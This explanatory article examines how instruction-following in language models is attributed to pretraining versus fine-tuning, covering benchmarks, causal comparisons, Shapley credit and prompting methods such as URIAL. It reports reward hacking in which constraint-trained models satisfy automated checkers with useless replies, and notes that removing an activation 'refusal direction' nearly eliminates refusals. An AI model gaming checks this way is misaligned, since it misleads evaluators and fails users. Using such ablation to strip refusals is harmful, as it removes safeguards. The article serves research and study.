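# Does fine-tuning cause instruction-following? How language-model behaviour is attributed to training stages

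## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning causes instruction-following?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train the model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is called the base model, and it is good at continuing documents. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a much smaller, chosen dataset or with a chosen reward. When given a request, the base model usually continues the text, while the fine-tuned model usually answers the request.

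Instruction-following means producing a response that does what the prompt asks instead of continuing the prompt as text. People commonly credit fine-tuning with this behaviour because it appears after fine-tuning. They may be right, but the timing alone doesn't establish that, because pretraining may already have supplied most of what the behaviour needs. The same question arises for unwanted behaviour. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of racial bias in a model, where a developer has to know whether the bias emerged in pretraining or in fine-tuning.

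### From continuing text to answering

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" as its running example. A base model might continue it with "Give me a recipe for cake", as if the sentence came from a list of requests. A tuned model would begin "Tiramisu is made by" and go on to the recipe. These continuations are illustrations, not sampled outputs, but real base models behave roughly like this. In a blog post with the same title, Hewitt reports that the pretrained model largely generates more questions or formatting tokens. Continuing with another request is no mistake by the standard of the base model's training, since many web pages list one request after another.

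Several kinds of training come between the two behaviours. Mid-training is a late part of pretraining that uses selected data, which today often includes questions with answers and text already written as instructions. All training after the base model is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of chosen responses to chosen prompts; when the data are pairs of instructions and responses, it is called instruction tuning. Preference training takes two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and shifts probability towards the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

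The loss for instruction tuning is short enough to write out. For k pairs of an instruction and a response, training minimises

loss = (1/k) · Σ −log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

where p(response | instruction) is the probability that the model gives to the whole response once it has read the instruction. The model writes token by token, so this probability is a product of next-token probabilities. A two-token reply whose tokens get 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1 and a loss of about 2.3. If training lifts both tokens to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.2. This is the pretraining objective over again, on different text and counted only over the response. It contains no term for obedience. Whatever a tuned model does with a request unlike any in its dataset is generalisation, and the formula leaves open how much of that generalisation pretraining had prepared.

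Two pieces of formatting, the chat template and the end-of-sequence token, matter more than they seem to. A chat template is a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. The end-of-sequence token comes after the response, and the software stops generating when the model produces it. Because the training text includes this token, instruction tuning also trains the model to stop. Hewitt notes that base models tend to go on and on, and that the end-of-sequence token does not become the most likely choice nearly early enough. A base model could therefore begin a decent recipe and still produce a poor reply because it runs on into something else.

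Base models also differ in how well they respond to a chat template. The blog post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that a small Qwen 1.5 base model handled the Qwen chat template without trouble, which surprised the experimenters. Gemma 2 9B's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given Gemma's template, so they had to adjust the markers before they could test it. Testing Gemma with only the original template would have shown a larger gap between the base and tuned models than testing with the adjusted prompt.

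### Two tests, and what each counts as following

Hewitt and colleagues concede that responses range from worse to better, with no single point at which instruction-following begins. Any causal claim therefore needs a test that scores behaviour numerically. Most claims rely on one of two tests, which measure different things.

AlpacaEval compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model on a fixed set of 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into a public chatbot demo. For each instruction, a third model, the judge, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's response to the baseline's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model compared with itself gets 50%.

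The judge has a weakness for long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, took one version of GPT-4 and changed only a line of the prompt, asking it to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its own standard self ran from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's past verdicts:

log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

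The model term represents the model's overall quality relative to the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two responses, but levels off when the difference is extreme. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, which estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model's response if both responses had been equally long. The range for the same GPT-4 model narrows to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous responses, rises from 0.94 to 0.98.

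Controlling for length removes much of the effect of verbosity on win rates, but not all of it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. A five-point gap between two models on this test could therefore be due to verbosity.

The choice of opponent affects a win rate as much as the length correction does. On the public leaderboard the opponent is a version of GPT-4, and Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-tuned model, wins 5.9% of length-controlled comparisons against it. Alpaca answers requests, but its answers are worse than GPT-4's. To separate models that answer from models that don't, Hewitt and colleagues compared each model with an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, so a 50% win rate means "as good as ordinary instruction tuning". They found that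 outputs typical of base models score in the low single digits and that models with reasonable responses score above 10%. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B wins 2.4%. A 5% win rate can therefore come from a model that follows instructions poorly or from one that hardly follows them, depending on the opponent.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which checks responses with a short program instead of a judge. It covers 25 kinds of instruction, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas, a reply entirely in JSON, or a required closing phrase. Each of its 541 prompts combines a request with one or more of these instructions. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also accepts a response that passes after the program removes bold formatting or the first or last line, so that an opening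 like "Sure, here it is:" does not count as a failure. Zhou and colleagues note that loose scoring introduces errors of its own, because a reply that exceeds a word limit can pass once the program deletes a line.

Some of the instructions are also very easy to satisfy by accident. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires fewer than 487 words, so almost any short text passes, whether or not it mentions ice. High-scoring models also have little room left to improve. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reported that many leading models already scored above 80%, some with as few as 2 billion parameters. The paper's replacement benchmark, IFBench, uses 58 new kinds of constraint.

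Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments also show how much the two tests can diverge. They trained models by reinforcement learning with a reward based only on whether the response meets the attached constraints. The scores below include those of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at successive stages of training.

| Model and training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 12.4 |
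| Tülu 3 8B, then preference training | 81.1 | 33.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, then reinforcement learning on checkable constraints | 92.2 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, reinforcement learning on checkable constraints only | 87.8 | 1.1 |

IFEval and AlpacaEval scores rise together through the ordinary training stages but diverge under the specialised reward. The model in the last row follows instructions very well on IFEval, but it almost never gives the better answer on AlpacaEval and solves 15.3% of the school mathematics problems in the benchmark GSM8K. Part of the IFEval gain comes from training on IFEval's own constraints, though Tülu's score on the unseen constraints of IFBench also rose, from 25.5 to 44.6.

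Following a constraint can conflict with doing the task well. Pyatkin and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word occurs twice. Many models write the recipe and ignore the constraint, while models with the specialised training tend to follow the constraint but write a worse recipe. In a real example, a model was asked to find the price cut that would maximise a flower shop's profit, and to include a list of words in its answer. It filled its reply with the listed words in bold, repeated over and over.

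Newer models have the problem too. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request on its own, and judges rated the explanation it wrote 9.33 out of 10. With the added demand for exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which earned full marks from the checker and 2.00 from the judges. They trace the failure to a missing factor. Write x for the request, c for the constraint and y for the response. By Bayes' rule,

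p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

so a good response has to meet the constraint (the factor with c in front) and also be a likely answer to the request (the factor with y in front). A program that checks constraints measures only whether the response meets c. AlpacaEval's judge looks at something closer to the quality of y as an answer to x. Across five model set-ups, training on the checker alone raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 27.0 to 44.9 and lowered response quality from 4.5 to 3.0 on a ten-point scale.

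The trade-off can be avoided. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for general answer quality, Tülu reached 86.1 on IFEval and kept 31.6 on AlpacaEval. But scores on the two tests still depend on different aspects of training, and not only under reinforcement learning. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), selecting a smaller and better set of tuning examples improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset still gave higher IFEval scores. The two tests could therefore give opposite but correct answers about which part of fine-tuning produces instruction-following.

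### The effect of a training stage

With the test settled, the causal claim can take an exact form. Statisticians define an effect through potential outcomes: the outcome that one subject would have under one action, and the outcome that the same subject would have under another. Zhang and colleagues carry this over to training. Let Y(1) be a model's score when a given stage takes place and Y(0) the score it would have had if the stage had not. Then

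effect of the stage = Y(1) − Y(0)

Only one of these outcomes happens to a given model, so evidence about the other has to come from elsewhere. In medicine, researchers can never observe both outcomes in the same patient, because no one can both take a drug and not take it. The comparison is easier in machine learning because developers save copies of a model during training. The model from before the final stage may therefore exist as a file that anyone can run.

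It is harder to define "without" for earlier stages. Zhang and colleagues take it to mean skipping the stage's updates while still running all later ones. A model without supervised fine-tuning would then go directly from pretraining to preference training or reinforcement learning. The results of Pyatkin and colleagues come close to such a case. They ran their constraint training on the Llama-3.1-8B base model and on a Tülu model built from it through supervised and preference training. The base model then scored 88.2 on IFEval and the Tülu model 92.2, so the two intervening stages added about four points once the later stage had run. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the base model got a different template and more room to reason, but it shows that the effect of a stage depends on what follows it.

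Whether something causes an outcome also depends on the alternative it is compared with. In *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, Greenland (2005) points out that smoking a pack a day causes lung cancer relative to not smoking, but prevents it relative to smoking two packs. "The effect of smoking a pack a day" therefore has no meaning until someone names the alternative. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* likewise defines an effect as a comparison between two treatment levels in the same individual.

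The effect of fine-tuning can be measured against at least three alternatives. The simplest is no further training, so the fine-tuned model is compared with the base model. The difference between them includes the effects of everything that fine-tuning added: the extra training steps, the template, the end-of-sequence token, and the instructions and responses themselves. The second alternative is the same amount of additional pretraining on ordinary text. This narrower comparison shows whether the chosen data did anything that more training of any kind would not have done. The third is fine-tuning on different data, which can be narrower still, depending on how different the data are.

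The measured effect of instruction tuning depends on which model is used for comparison, as Hewitt and colleagues' figures for Llama-2-7B show. They trained their instruction-tuned model on 1,030 broad examples and scored other models against it, so its own score is 50% by definition. The base model scored 2.4%, which puts the effect of instruction tuning at about 48 points. The same base model fine-tuned on 1,000 chess games, in the same chat format, scored 2.1%, which also gives an effect of about 48 points. But a model trained on the instruction-tuned model's training responses, with the instructions deleted, scored 43.3%, which gives an effect of about 7 points. These estimates answer different questions, and the claim that "fine-tuning causes instruction-following" doesn't specify which comparison is meant.

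The chess result shows that additional training in a chat format is not enough by itself to produce instruction-following. But the chess model replied to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this may be because nearly all games open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of the reply very predictable. Training that pushes a model so strongly toward one kind of reply may have hidden an ability to follow instructions that milder training would have left visible.

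### Necessary, sufficient, and the trouble with shares

Everyday talk of causes mixes necessity and sufficiency. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have occurred without it, and sufficient if it brings about the outcome whatever else is the case. Most causes that people care about are not sufficient. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman built a model around this in 1976. *Educational note*, a short guide to types of causes, describes a sufficient cause in this model as a combination of component causes that together inevitably produce the effect, and the same disease can have many such combinations.

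Whether a cause is necessary then depends on the case. *Sufficient component cause simulations* describes a cause of a particular case as necessary at the moment the case occurred, with other conditions held fixed, even though some other combination could have produced the same outcome. Fine-tuning can therefore be necessary for a given chatbot to answer a given bare request, because its base model would continue the text instead, and still be unnecessary in general, if a few worked examples in the prompt would have got the base model to answer. Fine-tuning is hardly sufficient, because training on a thousand examples would not enable a network with random weights to explain what tiramisu is.

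It follows that the shares of an effect attributed to its causes need not add up to 100%. *The causal pie model* uses Rothman's example of the lights in a house, which need bulbs, wiring, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one is missing, the house is dark, so each is fully responsible for the light, and the five add up to "500% causality".

Numbers make this plainer. **The following example is invented.** Suppose that someone could build a model with or without pretraining and with or without fine-tuning, and that a test of instruction-following gave these scores out of 100:

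| | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **No pretraining** | 0 | 5 |
| **Pretraining** | 10 | 80 |

Fine-tuning adds 70 points to a pretrained model and 5 points to one without pretraining, so "how much does fine-tuning add?" has two correct answers. The difference between them, 70 − 5 = 65, is the interaction, which is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the presence of the other. Calculating it from the effect of pretraining gives the same result, since pretraining adds 75 points with fine-tuning and 10 without, and 75 − 10 is also 65. If the test had a pass mark of 50, only the model with both stages would pass, so each stage would be necessary in this set-up and neither would be sufficient.

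Of the 80 points, 10 come with pretraining alone, 5 with fine-tuning alone, and 65 only with both. To say what percentage of the behaviour is due to fine-tuning, we would have to decide how much of the 65 to credit to each stage, and the table gives no basis for doing that.

There are rules for deciding it anyway. The best known is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, describe it as the contribution a player makes on joining a team, averaged over all the orders in which the team could assemble. With two stages there are two orders:

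| Order | Credit to pretraining | Credit to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining joins first | 10 | 70 |
| Fine-tuning joins first | 75 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 42.5 | 37.5 |

The averages, 10 + 32.5 and 5 + 32.5, are each stage's solo score plus half of the interaction. The half comes from the rule, although someone could easily report as a finding that pretraining contributes 53% of the behaviour and fine-tuning 47%. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four axioms: the shares add up to the total; a player that never changes the score gets nothing; shares for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each; and players that contribute identically to every possible team get equal shares. Frye and colleagues drop the last axiom, symmetry, which allows any weighting of the orders. In the invented example, pretraining's share could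 then be anything from 10 to 75.

Pretraining comes first, and if all the weight goes to that order, fine-tuning gets 70 of the 80 points. This fairly describes how the score changes during training. As a way of dividing credit, however, it assigns the whole interaction to whichever stage comes last. The same rule would give a light switch nearly all the credit for the light, because someone closes it after the wiring is installed.

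The choice of weighting can also change rankings in real cases. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When they weighted all orders equally, sex was credited with a fairly small share of the network's accuracy. When they put sex, age, race and native country ahead of features that come later in life, such as education and marital status, sex received the largest share of any feature, although the network and its predictions were the same. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues more broadly that using Shapley values to measure importance creates mathematical problems, and that fixing them requires causal reasoning. For training stages, the four scores and the interaction already contain all the available information, so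 a Shapley split adds nothing about the model, though it may be useful when someone must divide a bill.

### What else could explain the gap

Even with the alternative named, Y(0) is often missing, and researchers put some other number in its place. Pyatkin and colleagues leave the "before" scores of their base models blank, on the grounds that a base model has no chat template to test it with. A reader who wanted the effect of their training on Qwen's base model would have to borrow a figure from elsewhere. Greenland shows what such borrowing costs. Call the stand-in S. The apparent effect is Y(1) − S, the true effect is Y(1) − Y(0), and the error is the difference between them:

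(Y(1) − S) − (Y(1) − Y(0)) = Y(0) − S

If S comes from another company's base model, the error includes the effects of every difference in data, model size and methods between the two companies. This is called confounding, because something other than the training stage differs between the two models and also affects the score.

Other rival explanations include bad prompting and instruction data in the pretraining corpus. Bad prompting makes the measurement of the base model inaccurate, even when it is the right base model. Instruction data in the pretraining corpus don't make the measurement inaccurate, but they change what it means, because the "untuned" model has already had some tuning. Each explanation needs its own control, since a control for one may not rule out the others.

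| Rival explanation | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompting of the base model | Try several formats and give the base model its best one | Gemma 2 9B's base model needed an adjusted template in *Base LLMs refuse too* |
| Instruction data already in pretraining | Use a base model whose corpus leaves such data out | Hewitt and colleagues repeated their tests on OLMo-7B, whose makers had put in none on purpose; its base version won 4.7% |
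| Extra training as such | Train the same base model for a similar time on other data | The chess-tuned Llama-2-7B won 2.1%, against 2.4% for the base |
| Chance | Repeat the training and report the spread | Hewitt and colleagues averaged over five training runs |
| Differences between model families | Compare tuned and untuned versions of one base model | Llama-2-7B's base version played against its own tuned version |

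## What does comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version show?

The base model is the most natural stand-in for what a fine-tuned model would be without fine-tuning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made fine-tuning famous with such a comparison in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and trained it in three steps. First, about 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote good responses to prompts for supervised fine-tuning. The labelers then ranked several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the team trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

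Labelers then compared responses to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. They also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so on these prompts, having over 100 times as many parameters did not make up for the lack of fine-tuning. Because those two models differ in both size and training, comparisons between models of equal size show the effect of fine-tuning more clearly, and labelers preferred the tuned models in those too.

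Ouyang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples before each request, to encourage it to answer. Two team members each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted their two best prefixes, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score on a separate set of prompts. InstructGPT's win rate was 85% against GPT-3 without the prefix and 71% (±4 points) against GPT-3 with it, so two hours of work on the wording removed 14 of InstructGPT's 35 points above parity. A longer search might have removed more. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions, and labelers rated that model about level with GPT-3 plus the chosen prefix.

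The test prompts could have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for its earlier versions. The team therefore repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3, most of which weren't phrased as instructions, and the results did not change significantly. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version rules out many confounders. InstructGPT began with GPT-3's weights, so the two models share their architecture, size and pretraining text, and none of these can explain why InstructGPT follows instructions and GPT-3 doesn't. The difference could still have other causes, such as extra training or, in newer models, instruction data in pretraining. The most immediate problem is that the base model's score depends as much on its prompt as on its training.

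It helps to write s(m, p) for the score of model m with prompt format p. Two different quantities then go by the name "effect of fine-tuning":

effect on a bare request = s(tuned, bare) − s(base, bare)

effect after elicitation = best s(tuned, p) − best s(base, p)

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, decoding or light training. A base model and its fine-tuned version can be compared without special elicitation, or with each elicited as well as possible. The first comparison measures the change in behaviour that a user notices. The second comes closer to measuring what fine-tuning added to the model's abilities. The two differences can have opposite signs, for example if the fine-tuned model does better without special elicitation but worse when both models are elicited well.

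### How much depends on the prompt

A chat template can improve a base model's output or ruin it. Raschka points out that a base model is not guaranteed to interpret the role markers that a particular chat application uses. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that Qwen 1.5's base model worked with its template unchanged. Gemma 2 9B's base model did not, but replacing "model" with "assistant" in the template and adding colons after the speakers' names was enough to fix its output.

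For a third model, LLaMA 1 7B, they removed help from the prompt. The prompt for its tuned version, Vicuna, opens by describing a helpful and polite assistant, and they deleted that description so that the base model could not pick up the role from it. In any such comparison, the base model's score depends on how much help the researchers decide is fair.

Researchers tested whether models refuse requests before fine-tuning, since many people had attributed refusal entirely to that stage. They gave three base models and their fine-tuned versions 100 harmful requests each, and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the fine-tuned versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. Fine-tuning therefore added about 42 percentage points in this test,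 less than half of the 90 points one would attribute to it by assuming that base models never refuse.

Subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones gives a direction in the space of activations. Adding that direction to the base models' activations made them refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, removing it almost eliminated refusals, and a direction taken from the tuned model also worked on the base model. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism already in the base model.

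LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Its base version refused 48% of the harmful requests, though this figure is rough because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's refusal rate. Removing the direction made little difference, and the base model's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. LLaMA 1 is the only one of the three models whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, so the other two may have learned some of their refusals from chatbot text. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model and sometimes just repeated the instruction, so it is hard to say what caused the difference.

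Prompting can also be unfair to the tuned model. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models on short stories in which one character moves an object, sometimes while another is away. Each story ends in an unfinished sentence such as "David thinks the wine is in the". The models did not have to write anything. The score came from the probabilities they gave to the two possible places:

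log-odds = log p(original place) − log p(new place)

A positive value is correct when David missed the move, and a negative value is correct when he saw it. This method avoids problems with rambling or failure to stop, but it can put tuned models at a disadvantage because pretraining prepares a model to continue unfinished sentences, whereas instruction tuning uses requests. Trott and colleagues deliberately used the same format for every model, then tested how much it had lowered the scores of the 21 tuned ones. When they put the story into each model's own template and ended it with a question, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best score did not improve. The disadvantage was therefore small here, though it might be larger in tests that require a written answer.

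### Three examples in place of fine-tuning

If a prompt can recover part of the effect of fine-tuning, a better one might recover nearly all of it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) built such a prompt, called URIAL, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. It relies on in-context learning, in which a model performs a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. The 1,011-token prompt opens with a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three example questions with answers, and the same examples precede every new request.

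The style of the answers matters a great deal. Each one opens with a friendly response to the question, usually goes through numbered points, and closes with a summary. One of the three questions is about how best to torture a friend who stole some money, and the sample answer contains sympathy, a refusal and a better suggestion.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT then rated responses to 1,000 instructions on six qualities, each from 1 to 5. These are some of the scores:

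| Model | How it was set up | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Base, simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | Base, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B | Base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | Official chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | Base, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B | Official tuned version | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
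| Llama-2-70B | Base, simple template | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B | Base, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B | Official chat version | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

When the base model is prompted with the simple template, fine-tuning appears to add 1.57 points on Llama-2-7B. With URIAL, the difference shrinks to 0.14 points, most of it from safety. The two stronger base models score higher with URIAL than their fine-tuned versions do.

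Some of this may reflect the judge's taste. With the same weights, Llama-2-7B scored 3.18 when prompted with plain examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Its replies averaged 87 words with the plain examples and 200 with URIAL, whose examples show the model the long, well-structured format that such judges tend to favour. The same objection applies to the tuned models, which are also trained to produce a format that people like.

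URIAL did less well on a harder test. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, which scores answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. The official tuned version averaged higher than the base model with URIAL in all nine pairs. On the first question alone, URIAL won two of the nine, with Llama-2-70B and an early Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had also tested. The gap was larger for newer and stronger models. Llama-3-70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after tuning. GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI let the researchers use, scored 7.96 on the first question but only 5.04 on the follow-up, while the tuned GPT-4 scored about 9 on both.

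The low follow-up scores are partly due to URIAL's examples, which contain no second turn. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a two-turn version of the prompt, its follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the 7.73 of its fine-tuned version. They also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, using as few as 3 and as many as 4,000. With good data, the two methods scored almost the same on the first question, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second.

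The same experiments showed that the settings used to generate text (decoding) also affected the results. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one; at zero it never does. URIAL's tests used a temperature of zero and a penalty on repeated tokens. With those settings, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first question without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. A large part of URIAL's apparent success with this model therefore came from the decoding settings. The base model did much worse at some other settings, while the tuned version scored about the same at all of them.

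A base model spreads more probability over unhelpful continuations, and a high temperature makes them more likely to be sampled. Fine-tuning makes good replies likely enough that the model still produces them when the sampling settings are poorly chosen. This is useful, but it is different from teaching the model how to reply.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the questions and answers in URIAL's examples separately. Mistral scored 6.94 when given three answers without their questions, almost the same as the 6.99 it scored with the full examples. With three questions and no answers it scored 5.90, below the 6.52 it scored with a prompt containing no examples. Hewitt and colleagues had found much the same in fine-tuning, where training on responses alone recovered most of the benefit. The match between question and answer still seems to matter when both are present, because pairing each question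 with the answer to another one cut the score to 5.04, lower than with questions or answers alone.

### Which tokens change

Lin and colleagues compared base and tuned models token by token to get more direct evidence of what tuning changes. The tuned model first answers a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the base model then receives the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and ranks the possible next tokens. They call a position unshifted if the base model ranks the tuned model's token first, marginal if it ranks it second or third, and shifted if it ranks it lower.

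For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. In each of three pairs of models, between 5% and 7% of positions were shifted. The shifted tokens were mostly words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot", while words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly unshifted. Shifts were concentrated near the start of a reply. Consistent with this, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues found that LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, only taught models how to begin a response and which style tokens to use.

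Lin and colleagues read their result as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that tuning selects the format in which the model shows them. The result is good evidence for the claim about knowledge, but much weaker evidence that tuning changes little about behaviour.

At every position, the base model is given the tuned model's text so far, including the opening that marks the text as an answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would have written the reply on its own. It might have written another question instead, and then its high ranking of "Chihuahua" forty tokens into a reply about small dogs would not have mattered. Suppose, for simplicity, that each token independently has a 77.7% chance of being the base model's first choice. The base model would then have a 0.777¹⁰,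 or about 8%, chance of writing the first ten tokens of the tuned reply unaided. The true figure may be lower, since early tokens shift more than late ones.

A single token can also determine whether a reply complies or refuses, as with "I can" and "I cannot". The end-of-sequence token is one token in a reply of hundreds, but without it the model keeps generating text. An average over all positions gives these tokens the same weight as a token that completes a long word.

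It is also unclear how impressive 77.7% is. Grammar and spelling determine much of any text, so even two unrelated models would agree on many tokens. But the comparison does show where tuning has its effect. If the base model can continue sensibly once it has the opening of a response, then much of what tuning has to do is make that opening likely. This is also why a prompt can largely replace tuning.

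### Do both models fail at the same tasks?

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, applied the idea behind URIAL to tasks with known answers instead of replies to users. They instruction-tuned 90 models, varying the base model, the training tasks and the random seed. The tuned model then attempted each task with no examples, while the base model had worked examples in the prompt.

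On school mathematics problems, the measured effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on whether the base model's prompt includes examples. Llama-2-13B's base model scored 0.7% on GSM8K without examples and 58.2% with them, while the fine-tuned version scored 51.0% without them. The fine-tuned model therefore scored about 50 points higher than the base model when neither had examples, but about 7 points lower than the base model with examples.

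Bigoulaeva and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation between the two models' scores across tasks. Their published averages for 21 tasks give a Spearman's rank correlation of about 0.68, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Some tasks are easier to get right by guessing, which could inflate the correlation, but subtracting the chance score on the 16 tasks that have one only lowers it to about 0.66. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not give models fundamentally new capabilities, and that pretraining data determines the limits of what tuned models can do.

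A correlation between rankings can't establish that, because it ignores how high the scores are. If tuning added 40 points on every task, the correlation would be perfect even though tuning had a very large effect. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the base model scored 37.0% with a few examples in its prompt, not far above the chance level of 33%, while the tuned model scored 80.7%. The tuning data included SNLI. The examples in the prompt had not brought the base model to the limit of what its pretraining made possible.

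Some tasks are hard for nearly every language model, which could also produce the correlation. Any two models' scores should rank the tasks in a similar order, whether or not the models share weights. In the same published results, the base version of Mistral-7B, from a different company, has scores with examples that correlate with the tuned Llama's at about 0.65. The correlation for Llama's own base model is hardly higher, at 0.68, so most of it probably reflects the difficulty of the tasks.

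The shared failures are more persuasive. In tracking seven shuffled objects, the tuned Llama scored 13.2% and the prompted base model 14.0%, where chance is 14%. When the instructions for a test of social reasoning were in Scottish Gaelic, both models dropped from above 60% to about chance. Tuning on 20,000 examples did not help where prompting had failed. But this was fairly light tuning of models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about much longer post-training. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also note that the models may have seen some of the test tasks during pretraining.

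### When the base model comes out ahead

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, went further and reported that base models often win. They tested 16 models with between 0.6 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and gave each one 20 attempts at a question. A single correct attempt was enough. These are the GSM8K scores for two of the larger pairs, in per cent:

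| Model | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 90.8 | 95.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, tuned | 58.2 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2, base | 98.9 | 97.9 |
| Kimi-K2, tuned | 67.6 | 95.8 |

Taken at face value, the scores mean that instruction tuning lowered Llama-3-70B's performance by 33 points with no examples in the prompt and by 4 points with eight. It's hard to believe that the tuned model lacked the ability to solve problems it solved when given eight examples.

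The two models also made their 20 attempts in different ways. For base models, Munjal and colleagues used a method that starts each attempt with a different first token and then always takes the most likely continuation, so the attempts had to differ. For tuned models they sampled repeatedly at a temperature of 0.05, which produces near-copies. This matters a great deal when one success in 20 is enough. If a model has a 10% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then

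chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 88%

If all 20 attempts are the same, the chance stays at 10%. The tuned models also had to give their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format. The base models wrote freely, and a small helper model extracted their answers.

Munjal and colleagues say they draw no causal conclusion about instruction tuning, and they leave a test with identical sampling for later. Their result shows that a base model with good decoding can solve most of these problems, but not that tuning made the other model worse at mathematics. Their medical results need even more caution, because the published scores of two different base models are identical in six of seven categories.

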